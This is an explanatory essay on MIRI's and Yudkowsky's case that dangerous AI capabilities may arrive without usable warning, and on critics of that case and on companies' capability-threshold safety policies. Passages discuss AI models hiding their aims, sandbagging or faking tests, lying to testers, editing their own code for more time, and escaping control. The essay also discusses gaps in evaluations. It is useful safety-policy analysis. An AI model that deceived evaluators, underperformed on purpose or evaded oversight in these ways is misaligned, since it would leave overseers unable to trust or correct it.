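# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI on why dangerous AI capability gains are unpredictable

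## What do Yudkowsky and MIRI claim, and which commitments are they judging?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argue that AI systems may become dangerous without a warning that people would recognise and act on in time. Since 2023, leading AI companies have named levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, tested their models for those abilities, and promised stronger safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches one of those levels. Yudkowsky and his colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on such promises. Supporters think this method can reduce risk without burdening models that pose none.

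Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon (2024), describes a first aim nearly the opposite of its present one. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. MIRI spent much of the next two decades on technical work on that problem. In December 2020 Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer (MIRI, *Our Team*) who then headed MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In October 2023 MIRI made Soares its president and Yudkowsky the chair of its board.

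### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if an AI model can do X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example about weapons.

The dangerous capability in this example is coaching a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The ideal test of whether a model can do this would set determined novices to build the weapon, give only some of them the model, and count who succeeds. That would be too dangerous to run, so testers use approximations. They can set people laboratory tasks that involve a harmless stand-in for the pathogen or,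 far more cheaply, ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on questions easier than the real task is presumably still some way from having the capability. A developer can also add a safety buffer by letting the commitment take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

Once a model has the capability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this likely means pausing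 development as soon as warning signs appear.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models very soon and people who think they will never arrive can accept the same commitment. Until a test comes back positive, it requires little beyond testing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its version in September 2023 as a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a name writers often use for other companies' documents too. Its thresholds led to numbered AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it defined the early levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely blank, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development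 as well at "Critical" capability. Under the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reached the testing threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company could either pause work or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and introduced the concept in 2023. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI set thresholds and would hold back a release, but METR lists neither among the companies that would halt development. This matters for MIRI's argument because a model that acts against its developers could do harm inside the company before any release. The weapons example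 concerns people who misuse a model, whereas MIRI mainly fears misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Only some of the policies, including Google DeepMind's, cover misalignment directly.

MIRI's criticisms date from 2023 to 2025, and the commitments they address have also become weaker since then. Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, but Firstpost reports that the company removed this clause in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". The roadmap remains part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

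### The texts

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues made the case over eight years, in pieces written for quite different readers.

- October 2017: Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), on why the signs of approaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly capable as a person) will stay open to dispute.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, including the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", when an error leaves nobody to correct it.
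- October 2023: Soares's review of company safety policies, MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), in which he welcomes stated conditions for pausing as a first step and finds no policy adequate.
- January 2024: Bourgon's strategy update, which announces MIRI's turn to policy.
- May 2024: MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, on how it means to persuade governments and the public.
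- November and December 2024: two papers by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI on what tests of AI models can establish, *Declare and Justify* (2024) and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for which MIRI's communications team assembled online answers to common questions, among them *Will there be warning shots?* (2025).

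### What MIRI asked for in 2024

In a January 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore set itself three objectives. Its policy work would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding had changed drastically and the systems could be kept out of malicious or careless hands. Its communications work would present MIRI's views to a broad audience. It would also continue some research, though probably at a lower priority than the other two. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

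MIRI long placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, despite little technical progress, because it thought an agreement would be so hard to enact and enforce. Bourgon says MIRI changed course because hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had declined and because its efforts to reach the public had gone moderately well. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Senator Schumer opened a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended by asking those present how probable they thought a doomsday was.

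This argument depends very little on capabilities being unpredictable. Bourgon mentions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, but as a reason to think that world-destroying AI might need few further advances in algorithms. MIRI said again in a December 2024 status report that it had changed strategy mainly because alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly. Someone could reject everything Yudkowsky has written about warning signs and still find the case for the 2024 strategy persuasive, or accept his point about warning signs and think the strategy hopeless.

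Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the January update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and she named how to regulate using metrics as a priority question for the next year or two. She and Barnett addressed that question later that year in the two papers on testing, and their conclusions were mostly discouraging.

MIRI thought that if governments lacked the will for a moratorium, the next best aim was an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decided they must. Its May 2024 communications strategy repeats both aims more bluntly, giving MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI expected ordinary lawmaking to reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise unless legislators came to believe that misaligned,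 smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, so it chose candour over diplomacy. In the meantime, it asked governments and AI companies to install the off switch, which it defined as international controls on computing power sufficient to halt any dangerous AI development, together with streamlined procedures for using them.

Unlike an if-then commitment, the off-switch prepares the means of stopping but leaves the decision about when to stop for later. Governments don't have to define a capability threshold in advance, but somebody must still notice the danger and be believed. Doubts about whether people will heed warnings therefore apply to the off-switch, MIRI's second-best proposal, as well as to the companies' promises. The full halt doesn't depend on a warning to begin, but Bourgon concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume. Bourgon also mentions Soares's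 suggestion that researchers instead pursue the enhancement of human intelligence, where the criteria for success would be clearer.

In the May document's list of things its communications team would not do, MIRI said it was not focused on building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because such work did not suit its strengths and others were already doing it. It also said that the capabilities that worry it most cannot really be demonstrated: "by the time they can, it will be too late". Yet it supported other groups' attempts to demonstrate intermediate or precursor capabilities, the weaker abilities expected to appear before a dangerous one. MIRI therefore still saw some value in early evidence, and its remark about being too late applies only to the most dangerous abilities.

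MIRI also does not object to every kind of threshold. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement to halt the advance toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The agreement would mainly limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research. The training limits are thresholds set in units of computation, which a regulator can apply before a model exists, without testing what the model can do. MIRI was still referring readers to the agreement in May 2026 (MIRI, 2026).

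### Four separate claims

MIRI's case against capability thresholds contains four claims that are easy to confuse with one another. Each describes a different way the weapons commitment could fail.

1. Dangerous ability may arrive suddenly. One model falls well short of useful weapons advice, and the next goes past the danger level before anyone tests it again, so the safety buffer never gives its warning.
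2. Tests may miss ability that is there. The model could already coach a novice, but the testers did not find the prompt, the software tools or the additional training that would bring the ability out.
3. People may not treat the signs as an alarm. The test works and the result is public, and the company, its rivals and the government go on arguing about what it means.
4. A triggered threshold may leave no safe next step. Everyone accepts the result and the company stops, while other developers are a short way behind and nobody knows how to make such a model safe.

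The four claims call for different evidence. Smooth and predictable growth in ability would count against sudden arrival, but it would not show that testers find everything a model can do. Better tests would not help a company that halts while its competitors continue. The claims can also be hard to tell apart in practice, because an ability that testers overlooked for a year will look like a sudden jump when somebody finds it. MIRI does not present all four as certain. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether there will be warning shots, meaning lesser AI disasters or scares that might prompt people to act.

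Yudkowsky and MIRI still accept that some things about AI can be forecast. In the fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky thinks people can rarely predict the timing of a major development with confidence more than a year or two ahead, but he allows that they can sometimes say useful things about its consequences. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. MIRI's staff also make forecasts. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI and the mean was 14.6. A majority gave estimates under ten years, and one researcher gave 52.

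## Why do they expect dangerous capabilities to arrive without clear warning?

The argument that dangerous capabilities may arrive suddenly is separate from the argument that people may not heed the warning signs, and some critics accept only one of them.

### Sudden gains in ability

The first item in *AGI Ruin* is about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After about a day, it had surpassed all human knowledge of the game. It did not stall at human level for lack of stronger players to learn from. Yudkowsky concludes that human ability will not cap AGI either, and that events will not by default move slowly enough for people to react easily.

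*The Problem*, a restatement of MIRI's case, gives a physical reason. The birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a leading critic, partly agrees. His reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), grants that there is probably no strong obstacle around human level and not much time between weak systems and very strong ones. But AlphaZero is better evidence that AI can surpass human level than that it will do so quickly. A Go program can play huge numbers of games in a day because the rules settle at once who has won, while an AI learning biology may have to wait for cells to grow.

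Yudkowsky's argument for the jump itself relies mostly on human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of the species' history their desires led them to do roughly that. This did not change immediately with farming, which he places some 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans. Technology, including contraception, then advanced in a burst that was very fast compared with the pace of selection. People also began to reflect on themselves far more and to be shaped far more by their culture. Many of the conditions that had tied human desires to reproduction failed together. In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, he expects a similar pattern in AI, where many of the assumptions that had kept a system safe fail at about the same time after a sharp gain in ability.

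Yudkowsky and Soares made a more cautious argument in 2025. They answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* in the online material that accompanies their book. They accept that progress looks smooth on some measures, but argue that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can set off a reaction that releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one other, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. A little extra uranium makes the difference, even though the physics is the same. Chimpanzee and human brains likewise have the same main parts, and the human brain is three or four times larger, but only humans have been to the moon. By comparison, AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years up to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate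 of that model's size is right.

Nobody knows what took humans over the threshold. It may have been language, abstract thought, or a combination of abilities that worked only once each was good enough. AI might now lack only long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or something nobody has thought of. If success depends on several abilities at once, improving each of them could produce a jump. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project needs five independent abilities and fails if any one of them fails. If each works 60% of the time, the project succeeds about 8% of the time. If each works 90% of the time, it succeeds about 59% of the time. Someone who tracked all five could have seen the change coming, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows what to track. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on precursor capabilities for warning.

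### The case for gradual progress

Christiano expects rapid but continuous progress. The forecaster Thomas Larsen reports in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that Christiano calls takeoff "slow" if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy takes more than twenty years to double at recent growth rates, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

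Christiano thinks AI will improve AI much as people do, through research, and will gradually get better at it, so there is no special moment when a system becomes smart enough to improve itself. Developers also keep training models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that holds back. Yudkowsky's usual example of a catastrophic ability is building molecular machines. Christiano argues that before any AI could do that, other AIs would have done something slightly less impressive, and would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He calls Yudkowsky's belief in sharp gains "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

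Christiano thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months, and that a catastrophe might look like an abrupt coup. He may since have moved closer to Yudkowsky, though the evidence is second-hand. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment by LessWrong forum user lc, reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. Whatever the probability, Larsen cautions that people tend to assume a slow takeoff also means that the world will recognise the danger or that alignment will be easier, and the definition includes neither.

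Critics also object that evolution is a single case and only loosely similar to AI training. Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might fail somewhere far beyond it. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the labour-automation company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that natural selection and AI training work differently. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts every number in the network directly.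 They think this is closer to how a brain learns, and they say upbringing predicts people's values fairly well. For example, children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will mostly condemn it too.

Yudkowsky anticipated such replies in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that evolution is the only observed case of an outer selection process producing a general intelligence, so people who set it aside are preferring less relevant evidence. A single case can show that something is possible, but we can learn little from it about how often that thing happens. The critics' points are also more relevant to what an AI will want than to how fast its abilities will grow. For speed, the important difference is that natural selection was not directed at producing engineers, whereas AI companies push for useful abilities at every step and so are less likely to produce a large one by accident.

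### Problems that stay hidden until they are dangerous

Much of the argument in *AGI Ruin* does not depend on how fast AI improves. The "first critical try" in point 3 comes when a system can, for example, get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn many things from weaker systems before then. But in point 12 he worries that greater intelligence opens up new options, so some problems will not appear at safe levels of intelligence, and others will return after developers thought they had fixed them.

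In point 13, Yudkowsky makes a rough estimate of this. He considers all the alignment problems of a superintelligence in the order in which they first appear as AI gets stronger. One of them is that an AI may change its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is and so deceive its developers. Yudkowsky does not know where this problem belongs in the order, so he guesses the middle, which means that about half of the problems first appear after it. By then, the AI may be able to hide them from its developers.

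The figure of half depends entirely on the guess about where deception falls among the 21 problems. If it were third, eighteen problems would follow it, and if it were nineteenth, only two would. A later problem also stays hidden only if the deception works. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and that its position hardly affects the odds of survival, because people who fail to solve it die anyway and people who solve it can go on to study the rest. This seems right, provided that developers can tell whether they have solved deception or only made it harder to detect.

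Point 14 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" concerns problems that may first appear when a mistake is already fatal. His example is an AI that has a clear way to kill and replace its developers and sees no reason to wait another month. No weaker AI has been in that situation. Developers can stage an imitation of it, but Yudkowsky expects training against the imitation to produce narrow fixes that would almost certainly break in a far smarter system. The developers would also be working outside their experience, with methods they had used only on safer systems. He allows that people might deliberately bring late problems out early, but they would have to foresee all of the problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work in the more capable system.

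The claims that AI will not stop at human level and that gains will be fast are about capability, while points 12 to 14 are about misalignment. If ability rose perfectly smoothly, the prediction of fast gains would be false, and there would be less reason to expect safeguards to fail all at once. But at some point an AI would still become able to overpower people.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that fast capability gains "have not arrived yet", and a commenter replies that danger can stay flat while ability climbs. If ability starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, and danger stays at zero until ability turns positive and then rises in step with it, nothing seems wrong for fifty months. Danger then starts to rise, although ability has never sped up. In the commenter's example, a model appears safe, but its successor, which is no bigger an advance than usual, fakes its way through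 the tests and tampers with the training of later models.

### Does the case need a jump at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2025) argues that this holds only if today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that people can learn nothing useful from studying them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects more than one try. Matthew Barnett and colleagues make a similar point using Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a stage where they are about this powerful, and that people will be able to correct problems during it, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

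In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms of MIRI replies that a civilisation may know a great deal about spacecraft and still get only one chance to deflect an asteroid. He says that practice on weaker AIs is useful, but that weaker AIs are an easier problem. He also points out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario cannot improve itself much until after it has taken control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't depend on explosive self-improvement. Their online answer likewise treats thresholds as a reason to act soon, not as a premise of their main argument.

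In the exchange that followed, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but kept her objection that the AI in the story needs only one night to acquire the will and the means to escape. She also doubts that a system becomes able to take over the world at some particular level of intelligence. The biologists she asked thought the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow experiments in the real world. In her view, there may be a wide range of intelligence in which AIs outdo human experts but still cannot take over, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond. She would have agreed with a book that argued for an unacceptably high chance of extinction, but this one argues that extinction is nearly certain.

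Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, takes the gradual view furthest. Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. He argues that the final model could come as a surprise only if earlier ones had hidden their aims perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. Yudkowsky appears to have answered in the comments that the gap he means is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill the observer, and that even if AI crosses this gap smoothly, solutions must still work on the other side. Another commenter described how a gradual series could go wrong if AIs can reliably hide their intentions above some level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers would then catch and study only the clumsy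 deceivers below the first level, and their methods would have to work all the way up to the second.

Harms is right that some last step cannot be rehearsed, however slowly capabilities advance. But smooth progress makes the rehearsals more useful, because many small steps give people more chances to catch deception while it is still clumsy. They also make it more likely that some model falls within a company's safety buffer. Near-certain doom seems to require either a sudden jump in capabilities or concealment that works early and keeps working, though a serious risk does not.

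A model would behave well whether it was hiding dangerous aims or had none, so good behavior cannot show whether the theory is true. Matthew Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable for this reason. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that models as able as today's would be easy to make friendly, and explained it only afterwards. Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's predictions always seem to take effect later. The charge of unfalsifiability fits the claim about hidden aims better than the claim about sharp gains, which anyone can check against measured trends. When Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his critics' expectations, one critic named near-zero failure rates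 on safety tests, or a full human understanding of the small 2019 model GPT-2, but added that even this would probably not change their overall view.

### Why signs may not become an alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 fire alarm essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had eight groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that each person tries to look calm while checking on the others, so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that there will be many disputable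 signs that AGI is coming, but none that works like a fire alarm.

Yudkowsky doubts that experts will give a clear warning, because he thinks not knowing how to do something feels the same two years before the breakthrough as it does fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasts failed, and he gives no count of those that succeeded. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" when they were right.

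At a conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of prominent AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months one reached about 70%, so the forecast held, but probably by a smaller margin than the panellist had expected.

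People can also explain away each success. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Yudkowsky writes, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with the tools they have, no longer found their work hard, or were impressed by how clever their AI seemed. Yudkowsky thinks all three will happen only when AGI has practically arrived. Christiano, who argues against him on sudden jumps, agrees that there may be no fire alarm, and expects no strong consensus before AI poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year.

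An if-then commitment can be seen as an attempt to build the missing alarm. The company decides beforehand which test result will count as a warning, so nobody has to be the first to react. Yudkowsky wrote six years before such commitments existed, but he already doubted that any agreed sign would be enough. He proposed a "law of continued failure", under which institutions that dismiss a danger thirty years away will probably also mishandle it when it is five years away.

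By 2025 he and Soares had a further explanation for inaction. *The Lemoine Effect*, another of the book's online supplements, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the subject is then hard to raise again even when the technology has caught up. They suggest that this has already happened with AIs that lie to their testers and with one that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. This explanation is more plausible than one based on denial because it doesn't require anyone to be stupid. It is too sweeping as a law about all alarms, though, since MIRI's own warning about extinction got a far better hearing in 2023 than it had before.

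In its answer on warning shots, MIRI adds that people may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. An AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needs better AI for defence, or that a smarter model would have detected the terrorist's deception. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line. AI developers cannot do the same for a model that misbehaves, and usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak possible.

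MIRI allows that a shock could change policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. An AI accident might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. Barak expects AI accidents of growing scale long before any AI could kill everyone, but he grants that people might explain them away and "still end up in a very bad place".

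## Why do they think capability thresholds give false assurance, and what do supporters reply?

A company that sets a capability threshold in advance hopes to avoid arguing later about which signs count. This works only if the test gives warning while there is still time to act. In two papers from late 2024, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that nobody can guarantee a timely warning.

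Their first paper, *Declare and Justify*, asks developers who use tests in a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe) to state and defend the assumptions behind those tests. In the second paper, Barnett and Thiergart identify two assumptions that safety cases often need. One is that if a model does not show a dangerous ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to do harm. The other is that testers will see precursor capabilities before models become dangerous.

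### What a test result can establish

If a model breaks into a program during a test, the testers know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less if it fails, because it may still have the ability. Tests therefore put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best it can do.

Their main example is a 2024 result for GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken. CyberSecEval 2 tests how well models find and exploit security flaws. At first, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of its buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model better software tools and a better way of working with them, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A company with a 50% threshold would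 have cleared the model in April and found it well above the threshold in June, though no one had retrained it.

This example involves one kind of flaw on one set of tests. Barnett and Thiergart say that scores on other benchmarks have often risen gradually while the model stayed the same. Outsiders also found the missing ability within about two months. The example shows how badly a first test can underestimate a model, but a team with more time and better tools might have avoided the mistake.

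How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. They can have advantages, such as a version of the model that never learned to refuse requests, or permission to train it on dangerous tasks. They lose those advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think adequate tests for misuse are possible in principle, though they consider it extremely likely that current ones miss something.

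Misalignment is harder, because the model itself may use abilities that no tester found. It may also deliberately do badly on a test. A test at the end of training could come too late if the training, or the company's own use of the model, gives the model the chance to escape control.

Anthropic had already granted the central point in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which states that it is not currently possible to put a true upper bound on what such models can do. The company tried to allow for this by counting a model as over the threshold if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could get it there. In a discussion of the policy, someone who had helped draft its testing method added that a model needed to succeed only 10% of the time to pass a task, and that testers should spend about $1,000 on computing for each task.

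The two sides therefore disagree less about what tests can show than about how much certainty a threshold needs. Christiano argued in the same discussion that the standards only have to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system is unsafe, not sort every system reliably into safe and unsafe. The person he was arguing with thought 90% was too low. That rate would be good for most safety tests, but it's hard to accept if, as MIRI expects, a single miss could kill everyone.

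### How a precursor can fail to give warning

A test of today's model gives evidence about a later model's dangerous capabilities only if those capabilities have precursors, testers can measure them, and they appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe three cases, which the weapons example can illustrate. The precursor might be answering difficult questions about laboratory work, and the danger might be coaching a novice through making a weapon.

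Companies plan for the case where a model starts to answer the questions well, a test detects this, and the company adds safeguards before any model can coach the novice. In a second case, the precursor appears first, but the dangerous ability follows before the next scheduled test. In a third case, the precursor gives no warning because the two abilities arrive together or the dangerous one comes first. This could happen if some other factor produces both. For instance, a better memory might improve a model's answers about laboratory work and also let it guide someone through months of it.

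Suppose a developer tests its models each time effective compute has grown *s*-fold, and danger arrives once effective compute has grown *g*-fold from the point where the precursor appears. At worst, the precursor appears just after a test, and effective compute grows almost *s*-fold before the next one. The gap between precursor and danger is therefore large enough to guarantee a warning only if *g* exceeds *s*. In that case, effective compute must still grow at least *g*/*s*-fold after the warning before danger arrives.

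When *g* is smaller than *s*, a warning depends on luck. If the precursor is equally likely to appear anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, the chance of a warning is ln *g* / ln *s*. With *s* = 4 and *g* = 2, this is ln 2 / ln 4, or one half. The tests are two doublings apart and the danger comes one doubling after the precursor, so the next test gives a warning only if the precursor appears during the second doubling.

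| Growth between tests (*s*) | Growth from precursor to danger (*g*) | Chance of a warning | Margin in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | certain | 1.5-fold |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 50% | none |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | certain | 3-fold |
| 10-fold | 6-fold | 78% | none |

The top row shows Anthropic's 2023 scheme. The company promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue while the tests ran. It added that more dangerous levels might require tests at every doubling, as in the third row.

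A 1.5-fold margin gives a company little time. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (an invented figure), a company that kept training would use up the margin in about nine weeks. That may be long enough to finish the tests, but probably not to build defences against spies. The scheme therefore relies on the company stopping training when a test is positive, as Anthropic promised at the time.

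The sixfold buffer is also much less certain than the fourfold interval. A company decides how often to test, but it can only estimate how far the danger lies beyond the precursor, since nobody has yet built the dangerous model. If a model turned out to have passed the next level already, Anthropic's procedure was for staff to lock down its weights at once and for senior managers to decide whether to delete them. The company would then change the policy, perhaps by testing more often. That response is sensible for a model that a terrorist might steal, but less reassuring for one that could act against the company before anyone ran the test.

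### A large gain in one step

Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so it can jump without new hardware. Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing, and then discovers a training method that makes its computing power ten times as effective. If nobody tests the next model until it is finished, effective compute will have grown tenfold between tests. Even a sixfold buffer then gives a warning only 78% of the time (last row of the table).

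Anthropic's tests during training should catch much of this. A model trained with the new method still starts out weak and passes through intermediate levels of capability, so the company can pause training to test it, if it notices how much better the method is. But Anthropic warned that a half-trained model may look weaker than it is because it hasn't had its final stages of training.

An improvement to a finished model is harder to catch because the model skips the levels in between. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% in this way. Anthropic planned to retest every three months for such improvements, which limits how long one can go unnoticed but not how large it can be. Barnett and Thiergart add that better elicitation could raise the precursor and the dangerous ability together. With no gap between them, *g* is 1 and the chance of a warning is zero, however often the company tests.

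Forum users argued over this soon after Anthropic published its policy. Vaniver, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, wrote that capabilities might appear suddenly at an unknown time, and was not convinced that testing at every fourfold rise was frequent enough. A commenter replied that this was an engineering problem, since more sensitive tests could make a warning as likely as anyone wanted. More sensitive tests do give earlier warning when a precursor appears before the danger, but they don't help when the two arrive together. They also produce more false alarms, and a company that has had several may be less willing to stop for the next alarm.

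Vaniver also worried that the scheme might work well for the early levels and so lead people to trust it for the later ones without good reason. Vaniver would prefer that a company have the stronger security in place before training a model that might need it. The policy did not specify whether a company should go ahead if its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold step would cross the threshold.

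Barnett and Thiergart still want companies to use thresholds, but they object to making tests the only trigger for precautions. They recommend "conservative red lines", under which a company halts development when a test comes back positive and does not resume until it can make a more principled case for safety. The lines should be much stricter than reliable tests would require, and outsiders should be able to check that the company keeps to them. They expect pressure after a positive result to find quick, incomplete fixes, or to dismiss the result because the science of testing is so young. They write that they "do not have an adequate answer" to the question of what would make AI systems safe instead.

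### Soares on what happens after the alarm

Nate Soares had made a different complaint a year earlier, when the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. His review for MIRI was more favorable to testing than its verdict suggests. He thought it was good that companies had begun to name conditions for a pause, and he called evaluations "at least harmless" and sometimes useful. He thought their main value was that they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary.

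Soares objected that companies keep building stronger systems by default and stop only if an alarm sounds. He would have found the situation much less dire if they had promised not to build stronger systems unless they really needed to, and had listed the signs that would show such a need. Under that rule, a test that misses a danger does less harm, because passing it does not by itself allow the company to continue.

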